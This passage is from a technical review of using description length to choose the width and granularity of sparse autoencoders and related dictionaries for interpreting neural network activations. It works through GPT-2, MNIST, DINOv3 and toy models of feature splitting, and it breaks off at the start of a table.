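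The calculation contains a slip. An index into such a dictionary takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits, and 13,993 is 7 times this number. But the formula adds the 7 bits for the value to the index and doesn't multiply by them, so the result should be

$$1 \times (7 + 1{,}999) \approx 2{,}006 \text{ bits}.$$

A reader of the forum version questioned the figure. Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed that they had multiplied by 7 and noted that 1,999 bits is still more than 1,405.

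The ordinary dictionary still gives the shortest of the three descriptions, but the one-hot code is now only about 1.4 times as long, down from 10 times. The one-hot code, which was the longest in the original figures, is now much shorter than the raw activation, at 2,006 bits compared with 5,376.

A bigger problem with the choice of $D$ is that the dictionary needs entries only for activations that occur in the data set, which are far fewer than the possible sequences. For a billion tokens, a dictionary with one row per observed activation has $D = 10^9$, and an index takes $\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$ bits. The sender doesn't need to send a value, since every row appears at full strength. The memorizing dictionary therefore takes 30 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the ordinary one, so memorization has a much shorter description length under the formula.

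### Can the decoder's cost be ignored?

The formula omits the decoder because the sender transmits it only once and the latents dominate in a large data set. For an ordinary dictionary this is a good approximation. The GPT-2 decoder has $25{,}000 \times 768$, or about 19 million, numbers. At 7 bits each they take 134 million bits, which is 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. The decoder's share stays small even if the numbers are more precise. Ramírez and Sapiro allow about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each number in the dictionary, where $n$ is the number of data points, and for a billion tokens this roughly doubles the share to 0.29 bits per token. Doubling the dictionary's width adds a similar amount for the decoder, while the longer indices add 65 bits per token.

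The approximation fails for the memorizing dictionary because the dictionary's width grows with the data. Each new activation adds a 5,376-bit row of 768 numbers to the decoder. The description lengths for a billion tokens are as follows.

| Description | Latents, bits per token | Decoder, bits per token | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse autoencoder, 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
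| One row per observed activation | 30 | 5,376 | 5,406 |

With the decoder included, memorization is the longest of the three descriptions, because it amounts to sending the raw activations inside the decoder and then an index for each one. Under this protocol, then, the decoder's length rules out memorization, and the argument for ignoring that length assumes a dictionary of fixed size.

The same problem arises with any sparse autoencoder, not only in the GPT-2 example. Because the sender rounds the latents, the decoder can produce only a finite number of reconstructions on a given data set. A new dictionary could therefore have one vector for each distinct reconstruction, and the sender could transmit a single index for each activation. The error would be the same as before. The average length of the index would be the joint entropy of the old latents, which is never more than the sum of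 their separate entropies. (Summing the entropies of the new latents separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, adds at most 1.44 bits.) So if the decoder's description length isn't counted, a dictionary with one active latent does at least about as well as any sparse autoencoder, and better if the old latents tended to occur together.

Researchers still differ on whether to count the dictionary. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use the same sender-receiver setup but assume the two have agreed on the autoencoder in advance. They also measure the rate by L0 alone, which does not penalize a wider autoencoder for its larger decoder or longer indices. This measure is reasonable for comparing autoencoders of the same width, but it cannot be used to choose the width.

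*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes a cost for each dictionary vector. Its objective adds up the squared error, a penalty on all the coefficients, and each vector's largest coefficient anywhere in the data. The paper interprets this last term as the cost of introducing a new vector. A vector that many data points share adds to the term only once, while a dictionary that memorizes the data adds to it for every data point. The term therefore discourages memorization for the same reason that counting the bits needed to write down each vector would, although it isn't a bit count itself.

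Testing on new data is another safeguard. A dictionary that has memorized its training set has no row close to most new activations, so its error on them will usually exceed the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on held-out data when the data set is small. This is sensible, but the protocol itself doesn't require it, because the sender only has to transmit the data at hand.

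Even counting the decoder doesn't rule out every form of memorization. If the tolerance is loose enough for each row to represent four activations, the decoder takes 1,344 bits per token and the index takes 28. The total of 1,372 bits is less than the sparse autoencoder's 1,405. To beat the unordered code, each row would have to represent five activations. A footnote in the forum version of the paper notes that trivial solutions cannot always be ruled out, because whether they can be depends on the tolerance and the data set. With more data, such a dictionary takes fewer bits per token, since more activations can share each row at a fixed tolerance. For activations with 768 dimensions, though, it might take an impractical amount of text for this to matter.

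## What features result when a dictionary is chosen by description length?

The formulas show which dictionaries get a low score, but not whether their latents make sense to a person. Several groups have trained dictionaries to find out. Nearly all worked with images, and only one, described last, used activations from a language model.

### Strokes from handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their selection procedure on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The autoencoders reconstructed the images' pixels directly, so there was no other network to interpret. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each active value to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied among the candidate autoencoders. The description length was the sum of the latents' entropies.

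The autoencoders were BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest latent values across a whole batch of images. This fixes the average L0 but lets some images use more latents than others. Since all the candidates have about the same error, a narrow dictionary needs more active latents than a wide one to reach it.

The dictionary with the shortest description length learned latents that look like pen strokes, long line segments that several digits can share. Narrower dictionaries learned smaller pieces of digits that could belong to many numerals. At the highest L0, the latents began to look like principal components, the dense patterns that explain the most variance. The widest dictionaries learned latents that resemble whole digits from the data set.

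Descriptions are long at both extremes because each activation takes bits to encode both when the latent is on and what its value is. If a latent is active on a share $p$ of the images, encoding when it is on takes $h(p)/p$ bits per activation, where $h$ is the entropy of an on/off variable. This equals the 5 bits used for the value when $p$ is about 8%. Fragments active more often than this use most of their bits on values, so the total grows with L0. For a latent active on one image in a thousand, encoding when it is on takes about 11 bits per activation.

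This total leaves out the decoder, so if the tolerance applied to the training images, a dictionary containing all 60,000 of them would easily have the lowest total, because each image would need only a 16-bit index. Using test error guards against such memorization and is therefore important to the result.

Ayonrinde and colleagues call the results of minimizing description length "more intuitive". For MNIST, they judged this by looking at pictures of randomly sampled latents, ranging from frequently to rarely active. They report no ratings by other people and no task on which the stroke features did better. Digits are also an easy case for this kind of judgment because we know that people write them in strokes, while we have no comparable expectation about the middle layer of a language model.

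They also noticed that description length started to rise at about the width where dead latents, which never fire, became more common. If this held in general, counting dead latents would be an easy way to find the right width, but they did not test it systematically.

### Blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used description length to choose the size of a unit instead of the number of units. An ordinary latent has a single direction, so it can represent how strongly something is present but not which variety of it. A property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, then takes many latents, each covering a small range. A block-sparse featurizer replaces the single direction with a group of $b$ directions:

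$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g.$$

Here $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains its $b$ coordinates, which may be negative. $S$ is the set of $k$ active blocks. Each block is on or off as a whole. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block describes which variety of the concept it is. For example, one block that responds to a rabbit's face places the nose and the eyes at different coordinates. With $b = 1$, the model is a kind of sparse autoencoder.

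Reconstruction error alone could not determine the block size $b$, because it would always favor the largest blocks. On held-out activations from the vision model DINOv3, reconstruction improved whenever the researchers added blocks, allowed more of them to be active, or made them larger. The improvement with size is expected, since a block of four directions can represent everything that a block of three can.

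To use description length, they had to choose how much error to allow in the activations. They based this tolerance on how well the activations still worked for vision tasks, rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passing them to simple fixed classifiers. Image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until the error reached 20% of the variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive and kept 95% of its accuracy only up to an error of about 10%. The main results use the 20% tolerance.

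With $G$ blocks in the dictionary, the description length of one activation at tolerance $\delta$ is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The left-hand term is the number of bits needed to specify the support, meaning which $k$ blocks are active. $L_\delta(z)$ is the number of bits for the coordinates inside those blocks. A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, so one whose variance is 16 times the tolerance $\delta$ takes 2 bits, and one whose variance is below the tolerance takes almost none. $L_\delta(r)$ applies the same rule to the residual $r$, the part of the activation that the blocks miss. The last term is the description length of the dictionary divided over $N$ activations. These are idealized lengths for Gaussian data, not the sizes of compressed files.

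The MNIST procedure excludes any autoencoder whose reconstruction error exceeds the tolerance. The residual term instead adds the bits the sender needs to correct the error to the description length, so models with different reconstruction errors can be compared fairly.

Blocks need fewer bits for the support term. With 8,192 blocks of four directions each, specifying which 16 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. An ordinary autoencoder with the same number of directions and active coordinates has to specify 64 latents out of 32,768, which takes about 664 bits.

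Fel and colleagues trained 288 models across three variants of the method, with block sizes from 1 to 32 and between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks. In the variant that keeps the directions within each block perpendicular, blocks gave a shorter description than single directions for every dictionary width and every number of active blocks. The best block size was between 2 and 4 and fell as the dictionary widened, probably because a wide dictionary can already cover one concept with several small blocks, so larger blocks add less.

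But this comparison doesn't measure the saving in the support term, because it keeps $G$ and $k$ fixed while $b$ changes. The support therefore takes the same number of bits for every block size, and a model with $b = 4$ has four times as many directions as the autoencoder it beats. The coordinates and the dictionary take more bits as $b$ grows, so the whole gain must come from a smaller residual. Comparing the two models in the example above would be a more direct test, and the sweep already includes both sizes.

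The number of dimensions is also less certain than the range of 2 to 4 suggests. In the variant with unrestricted directions, the best block size was between 1 and 3, where a size of 1 means a single direction. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

To check this, they measured how many dimensions a block uses when many are available. Even with 16, the average "stable rank" was between two and four, and they concluded that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average. However, they also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions. For two of the three variants, it was 60–66% of the available 16, or about ten dimensions. A typical feature therefore has about three dimensions or about ten, depending on how much weak directions count.

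There is better evidence that the blocks correspond to something real. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun in different positions. In a dictionary with three-dimensional blocks, the strength of one block tracked how much light reached the object, regardless of the object, and another block tracked the cast shadow. The researchers found these blocks by ranking all of them against the lighting, so the test shows that such blocks exist but doesn't show that they are typical. In the older image model InceptionV1, a single block covered curves of every orientation, while the model's curve-detecting neurons and ordinary latents each covered only some orientations. However, the researchers set that block's size, 16 dimensions, by hand.

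A follow-up, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), confirms that blocks can recover a curved surface as one unit where an ordinary autoencoder breaks it into fragments. But features still split across several blocks, even when the data contain no correlations that would encourage splitting. It also tests dictionaries with blocks of different sizes, which would suit concepts that differ in dimension. This failed because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training. So researchers can use description length to compare block sizes for a whole dictionary, but nobody has yet used it successfully to give each concept its own size.

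All of these results are for vision models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, just as single directions fit curved surfaces poorly.

### Putting the cost into the training loss

Selecting among trained models requires training many of them, which takes a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggested adding the entropy to the training loss, either with an approximate gradient or through a Bayesian prior. Researchers have since tried both.

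Parsimoniously activated dictionary learning takes the Bayesian approach. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimize

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|R\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_j \max_i |r_{ij}|,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the data, $D$ is the dictionary, and $r_{ij}$ is the coefficient of dictionary vector $j$ on data point $i$. As explained earlier, the last term is the cost of introducing new vectors. In the same reading, the squared error is the cost of the residual and the sum of all coefficients is the cost of the codes.

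Coefficients are converted to bits through the ideal code length, $-\log p$. If coefficients lie between 0 and 1 with probability density $\beta(1-r)^{\beta-1}$, a small coefficient $r$ has a code length of about $(\beta-1)r$ plus a constant. This gives $\lambda_1 = \beta - 1$, which the researchers can estimate from the data instead of searching for it.

The penalty on dictionary vectors discourages unnecessary ones, but it is harder to accept as a code length. It is proportional to a vector's largest coefficient, yet a vector takes just as many bits to write down whether that coefficient is 0.2 or 0.9. The penalty also seems too small. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the value that Zhao and colleagues derive, it is at most 1 unit per vector, which corresponds to a bit or two. By the rule that Ramírez and Sapiro used, a vector for patches of 8 by 8 pixels takes more than 450 bits when there are 20,000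 patches.

The experiments used a dictionary of 128 vectors and grayscale 8-by-8-pixel patches from two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty on vectors reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.112 to 0.099. The 2026 follow-up, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, also counted active vectors, those whose largest coefficient exceeds a threshold. The method used 19 of its 128 vectors, compared with 61 for a common type of sparse autoencoder that had a slightly higher error.

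Changing the number of vectors available is a more interesting test of how many features there are. When the researchers raised it from 32 to 512, the number of active vectors rose only from 13 to 24, and the error stayed close to 0.10. The number of active vectors therefore depends much less on the researcher's choice of width than it would in an ordinary autoencoder. But it still nearly doubled, and it also depends on the threshold for calling a vector active.

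Neither paper calculates a total description length in bits or tests whether people can interpret the vectors. The 2026 follow-up applies the method to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Compressing the visual activations that enter its language model by a factor of eight lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 78.5% to 76.9%. The compressed activations therefore keep most of the useful visual information, but the experiment did not examine features of text.

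### A language model test

The closest example for text is the binary autoencoder in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its latents are either 0 or 1, so each one's entropy can be easily estimated from the share of a batch on which it is on. The training loss adds up the reconstruction error, these entropies, and a penalty on latents that vary together. The penalty keeps the sum of the separate entropies close to the joint entropy. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

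The loss is still not a full description length. It has no term for the dictionary, whose width the researchers fixed at four times the dimension of the activations. They also set the weight of entropy relative to error by hand, at $10^{-7}$ per bit.

Cho and colleagues trained their binary autoencoder on layers of two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, and compared it with several other types of the same width. To score the latents, they had another language model describe what a latent's strongest tokens have in common, then judge whether the description fits new examples. At four of the five layers tested, the binary autoencoder had the most active latents and the most with a score above zero. At the fifth, an autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest latents did better on both counts.

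The average score, however, was lower than that autoencoder's at all five layers. At layer 11 of the 1B model it was 0.36, compared with 0.44. Cho and colleagues say this is because their method also finds complex features that are hard to put into words. They show that the average becomes competitive once they remove some low-scoring latents, but this is weak support for their explanation, since removing low scores raises any average. The experiment gives no clear evidence that penalizing entropy makes individual latents easier to interpret.

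The number of latents also depends on restricting their values to 0 and 1. An on/off latent cannot represent a continuous property such as color, so the autoencoder has to split the property among several latents. Cho and colleagues tested a version that combines several bits into one value. At layer 11, going from one bit per value to four reduced the number of active latents from 5,464 to 2,841 and the reconstruction error from 0.0110 to 0.0066. The dictionary width was the same in both cases, so the drop in active latents came from the change in the code.

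## Does the shortest description settle how finely features are divided?

In Cho and colleagues' experiment, changing the code changed how finely the dictionary divided the same activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues give two toy models of this that are small enough to work out by hand.

### Two concepts and their combination

Suppose the activations contain only two concepts, A and B, each present or absent. Their vectors are $v_A$ and $v_B$, so every activation is zero, one of these two vectors, or their sum. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and both latents fire when both concepts are present. Another dictionary has three latents that never fire together: "A without B", "B without A", and "A and B", the last with the vector $v_A + v_B$. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly.

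The dictionary of three always has the lower L0, because one latent fires where the other dictionary needs two. Its description can be shorter or longer. Say that A and B are each present at 10% of positions, independently, so that they occur together at 1%. With $h(p)$ for the entropy of a latent that is on with probability $p$, the two dictionaries take

$$2h(0.1) = 0.938 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2h(0.09) + h(0.01) = 0.873 + 0.081 = 0.954 \text{ bits}$$

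per position. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but makes the description longer, so the shortest description keeps A and B whole.

Now let A and B occur together at 8% of positions, with each still present at 10%. The dictionary of two takes 0.938 bits as before, since neither latent fires more or less often. The dictionary of three takes

$$2h(0.02) + h(0.08) = 0.283 + 0.402 = 0.685 \text{ bits},$$

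so splitting wins easily.

The break-even point is at about 2.5% of positions, which is 2.5 times the rate at which A and B would occur together by chance. For rarer concepts it rises towards $e \approx 2.7$ times chance. This condition is easy for rare concepts to meet. The average latent in the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 fires at about 0.26% of positions. For two concepts that rare, 2.7 times chance is a correlation of only about 0.004, and concepts that are even slightly related will usually exceed that.

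Rare concepts stay unsplit mostly because splitting adds a vector to the decoder. In a model of GPT-2's size, a third vector takes 5,376 bits. At 8% co-occurrence, splitting saves a quarter of a bit per position, which offsets the added bits after about 21,000 positions. For two concepts that each appear at 0.26% of positions and occur together five times as often as chance, this would take about 180 million positions. The same pair of concepts can therefore be two units in a small data set and three in a large one.

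Ayonrinde and colleagues also point out that if the width is fixed and one latent is still free, the combination "A and B" competes for it with directions that no latent represents yet. Adding one of those directions would reduce the error, which adding the combination cannot do, so the combination has to save more than the calculated break-even amount.

### Does compression alone make the choice?

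The calculation adds up the entropies of the latents as if the sender compressed each one separately. If the sender instead compresses them together, with one code word for each pattern that can occur, the average length is the same for both dictionaries. This is because both have the same four patterns (nothing, A alone, B alone, both) with the same probabilities. The average is 0.938 bits when A and B are independent, and 0.680 bits when they occur together at 8% of positions. A sender who is free to use the best code therefore has only one reason to prefer the dictionary of two, which is that it has one fewer vector.

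This holds for any two vocabularies that can be translated into each other without loss. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2016), in *Large Alphabet Source Coding using Independent Component Analysis*, use it to design codes for data with a great many possible symbols. Translation cannot change the joint entropy $H(z)$, so all that it can improve is the total correlation,

$$C(z) = \sum_i H(z_i) - H(z),$$

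which is the number of extra bits that the sender needs for treating the parts as independent. In the example with 8% co-occurrence, $C$ is 0.258 bits for the two latents and 0.006 bits for the three. Minimizing the sum of separate entropies thus means looking for the vocabulary whose parts are closest to independent. The idea goes back to Barlow's minimum entropy codes of 1989, which *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2015) describes in these terms.

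Independence may well be desirable in a feature, but it is a separate requirement that doesn't follow from compression. Independence also doesn't determine a unique vocabulary. Painsky and colleagues note that inverting any on/off component leaves the total entropy unchanged, so a latent that fires on everything except A has the same entropy as one that fires on A.

The rougher formula, $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$, gives a third result. Suppose that A and B are on/off concepts in the GPT-2 dictionary. An extra latent for their combination lengthens every index very slightly, adding 0.004 bits per token in total, but saves a 14.6-bit index wherever A and B occur together. If they do so at 1% of positions, the saving is 0.146 bits per token, so splitting gives a shorter description even though A and B are independent. It stops doing so only if they occur together less than about once in 4,000 positions.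 For the same activations, and with no error in any of the three, the joint code gives the same length either way, separate entropies favor keeping the concepts whole, and the list of indices favors splitting them.

### Animals and birds

In the other toy model, one concept includes the other. All birds are animals, so a "bird" latent need never fire without an "animal" latent. Let animals be present at 10% of positions and birds at 5%. A flat dictionary has one latent for birds and one for other animals, which never fire together, and it takes

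$$2h(0.05) = 0.573 \text{ bits}.$$

In the hierarchical scheme, the sender first transmits whether an animal is present, and only if so, whether it is a bird:

$$h(0.1) + 0.1 \times h(0.5) = 0.469 + 0.100 = 0.569 \text{ bits}.$$

The hierarchy is less sparse, with an L0 of 0.15 compared with 0.10, because a bird makes both latents fire. But it has a shorter description length, and Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this holds for any frequencies of the two concepts.

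With this code, the sender uses $H(A) + H(B \mid A)$ bits on average, which equals the joint entropy $H(A,B)$ by the chain rule. No lossless code can be shorter on average. The flat code is always slightly longer because it doesn't take into account that its two latents exclude each other.

But this comparison lets the sender use one latent to predict the other only in the hierarchy. If the sender may do the same in the flat dictionary, that dictionary also takes 0.569 bits. If the sender has to code "animal" and "bird" separately, as with ordinary latents, they take $h(0.1) + h(0.05) = 0.755$ bits, much more than the flat pair. Whether a concept of "animal" belongs in the shortest description therefore depends almost entirely on which dependencies the code may use.

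The result also doesn't extend to every tree. Suppose ten equally common kinds of animal each appear at 1% of positions. Ten flat latents take $10\,h(0.01) = 0.808$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues' rule for trees measures each child by its entropy given that the parent is active. With one child per kind, the parent takes 0.469 bits and the ten children another $0.1 \times 10\,h(0.1) = 0.469$, for a total of 0.938. The hierarchy is longer here because the rule doesn't account for the ten kinds excluding each other. If the code instead chose one kind out of ten in a single step, the total would be 0.801 bits, and the hierarchy would again be shorter.

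### Are the latents of real dictionaries indivisible?

In real activations, nobody knows the concepts beforehand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders find what they called canonical units. These units are unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from the set) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

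Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching", which moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. They had eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They call a latent novel if its vector has a cosine similarity of less than 0.7 with every vector in the narrower dictionary. Adding a novel latent usually reduced the reconstruction error, so it carried information that the narrower dictionary lacked. Latents above the threshold mostly repeated what was already there, and adding them increased the error unless the researchers removed their counterparts.

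In the 1,536-wide dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the 768-wide one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where that latent fires than on other inputs, about twice the gap for the wider dictionary. So some of what a wider dictionary adds is new information rather than a finer division of what the narrower one already captured.

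Leask and colleagues tested atomicity with a "meta-autoencoder", a sparse autoencoder trained on the vectors of another dictionary instead of on activations. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the vectors of the 49,152-wide dictionary. On average, four meta-latents were enough to approximate a vector. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others, including one for words that begin with a capital E. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents in one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

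The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width. This suggests that many latents in the wide dictionary combine things that a narrow dictionary represents separately. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance of the vectors, so almost half of the Einstein vector may not come from "scientist" and "Germany". Someone also chose the meta-autoencoder's width, so there is no more reason to consider its units atomic than those of any other dictionary. The experiment does show that a latent in a wide dictionary can be partly reducible.

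Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty for latents that combine features, and illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents has one for each color and each shape, and two fire on every input. A dictionary of nine has one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one fires. Minimizing description length would not avoid these combinations if the sender coded each latent separately. Suppose every input shows one colored shape and the nine combinations are equally likely, so that color and shape are independent. Then six latents take $6\,h(1/3) = 5.51$ bits and nine take $9\,h(1/9) = 4.53$, where $h$ is the binary entropy, so the dictionary of combinations gives the shorter description.

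It does so because the three color latents exclude each other, and coding them separately uses extra bits by ignoring that dependence. If the code treated color as one three-valued variable and shape as another, the two together would take $2\log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits. A single variable with nine values takes the same number of bits, so the two descriptions would tie again, and color and shape would win because their decoder is smaller.

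### Why dictionaries split hierarchies

When the base64 latent split into narrower ones, no general base64 latent remained. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the usual training loss makes this unavoidable, whatever the network does.

The argument concerns two latents whose vectors meet at an angle $\theta$. It uses the second latent's values at positions where the first is off, after subtracting the second latent's overall mean and rescaling so that "off" becomes $-1$. If the loss is at a minimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of these values. When two sparse latents are independent, the range is wide and any angle meets this condition. But if the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is always off where "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value $-1$. That requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the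 two vectors are really one direction. At any other angle, a small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only when some other latent fires.

A dictionary can avoid activating a "dog" latent and a breed latent together in two ways. It can drop the "dog" latent and have a latent for each breed, or it can keep a "dog" latent that does not activate on labradors. The second case is known as feature absorption.

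Dorrell checked the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary. None of the about 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the kind of text the dictionary was trained on, but violations did appear on French and German text and on computer code. On French Wikipedia, one latent fired at every position where a grammatical latent did. Whether a dictionary is flat or hierarchical can therefore depend on the text used to test it.

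The absence of an "animal" latent is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a concept of animals. The same is true of the shortest description when latents are coded separately, where the flat pair took 0.573 bits, compared with 0.755 for "animal" and "bird".

The theory describes the best possible dictionary, though, and training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most runs, some features could occur only together with a parent. None of the 200 autoencoders recovered the full set of features, and none merged a parent with its child, although the exact optimum for two nested features does merge them. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but their latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features and mostly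 pointed in other directions. In one setting, Plascencia trained for twice as long, which made hardly any difference. About eight features were active at once in this data, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, and the autoencoders were of the simplest type, so better designs may come closer. Still, a search over trained autoencoders can return a granularity that reflects the training method rather than any optimum.

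### Evidence for stable units

The most recent evidence suggests the opposite. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start by assuming that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, which they call atoms. If so, wider dictionaries should recover more of the atoms, beginning with the most common, and keep those that narrower dictionaries recovered.

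They trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the vectors in the 4,096-wide dictionaries had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider dictionary. This makes it unlikely that widening simply breaks every latent into smaller pieces. It conflicts less clearly with the results of Leask and colleagues, who also found that many latents have close counterparts at other widths. The disagreement is about the remaining latents, and about whether the combinations eventually disappear.

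Peng and colleagues think that a general latent lost to splitting returns when the dictionary is wide enough. In their example, a dictionary with room for only one latent for pets learns a general "pet" direction. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and loses the general latent. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". Splitting would then occur at intermediate widths. They observed this pattern in a latent for texts that begin with the letter "a", which got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest widths. But the dip vanished when they let the narrower dictionaries have as many active latents as the widest ones, so in this case the cause seems to have been too few active latents more than too little width.

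Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, identified by correlations, with chains such as food, potatoes, hash browns. Dorrell's theory predicts that optimal dictionaries contain no such nested latents. The results probably differ from the theory because Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active latents and did not penalize their total strength. When every text uses 128 latents, leaving the "food" latent inactive gains nothing. Correlated firing is also limited evidence of a real hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when one latent fires only with another, the two are often unrelated in meaning, and adds a condition on how they contribute to the reconstruction.

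The settings in which parents and children appear together have long descriptions, so a search for the shortest description within a loose tolerance would not select them. The 4,096-wide dictionaries had 32 active latents and the widest had 128. At 7 bits per value, the description length is 608 bits per text for the 4,096-wide dictionaries and 3,072 for the widest.

Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem that would settle the matter if its assumptions held. Suppose that at most $K$ atoms are active on any input. Then every dictionary that describes all activations exactly needs at least $K$ active latents on some input, and one with fewer vectors than there are atoms needs at least $2K$. The theorem assumes that the atoms' strengths vary freely. In the colored shapes example, combinations could reduce two active latents to one because a single "blue square" vector works when blue and square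 always come in the same proportion. If their strengths vary independently, no finite list of combinations can reproduce every mixture exactly. So the answer depends partly on how much the strengths of real features vary and whether that variation affects the later layers, which are empirical questions. It also depends on whether the description must be exact, because a few fixed proportions may be good enough if some error is allowed.

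### Does the number of features level off?

Another way to look for a natural granularity is to keep widening the dictionary and see whether the feature count stops rising. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small network of 64 hidden neurons, whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. The network learned three parity tasks of four bits each, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

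They did not simply count latents. For each latent, they computed its share $p_i$ of the total activation across all inputs, and defined the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

A hundred latents with equal shares give $F = 100$, and rarely used latents add little. In a layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 active latents counted as 5,600 effective features. $F$ uses the mathematics of code lengths, but it isn't a description length because it leaves out the reconstruction error and the bits for the dictionary.

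As the dictionaries grew from half the width of the hidden layer to 16 times its width, the change in the feature count depended on $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or somewhat above, the count leveled off. At 0.01 it kept rising across the whole range, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features. Bereska and colleagues regard the growth at 0.01 as spurious splitting, which is reasonable here because the task is known to be simple. For a language model, nobody knows what the plateau should be, and choosing $\lambda$ because it produces a plateau would assume what the test is meant to determine. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the counts to compare networks under identical settings, not as absolute numbers.

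Dorrell's theory offers an explanation for why $\lambda$ matters so much. Suppose that two latents with perpendicular vectors each fire at strength 1 on some data point. Their strengths add up to 2. A single latent pointing straight at the data point needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, for the same reconstruction. If there are latents to spare, it is therefore always cheaper to give that data point a latent of its own, and splitting continues until there is one for each direction in which data points lie. It stops sooner only if

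$$\max_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2 \le \lambda,$$

that is, if no data point is further than $\lambda$ from its reconstruction. (Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$ times the sum of the latents.) The sparsity weight is thus also a tolerance for error, and a dictionary stops dividing when what remains is smaller than that tolerance.

Continuous properties show this most clearly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as more latents, up to dozens, covered the circle in shorter arcs. With one latent active at a time, it takes about 18 evenly spaced vectors to reduce the mean squared error to 1% of the squared radius, and about 57 to reach 0.1%. The number of vectors depends on the error allowed, so neither count is a property of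 the circle itself. A block of two directions would represent the circle as one unit, which is roughly why small blocks did well in Fel and colleagues' experiments on images.

Covering a common property this way could also leave fewer latents for rarer features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because most of the other latents went to a single continuous feature. They could not determine whether real dictionaries do this. When the points on their artificial shapes also varied in distance from the center, the loss leveled off early, so the problem may be small.

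### How much depends on the tolerated error?

We can roughly answer this question for a real model using the eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared. The table lists each dictionary's L0, mean squared error, and description length, calculated as $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ with $B = 7$ bits per value.

| Width | L0 | Error | Bits per token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
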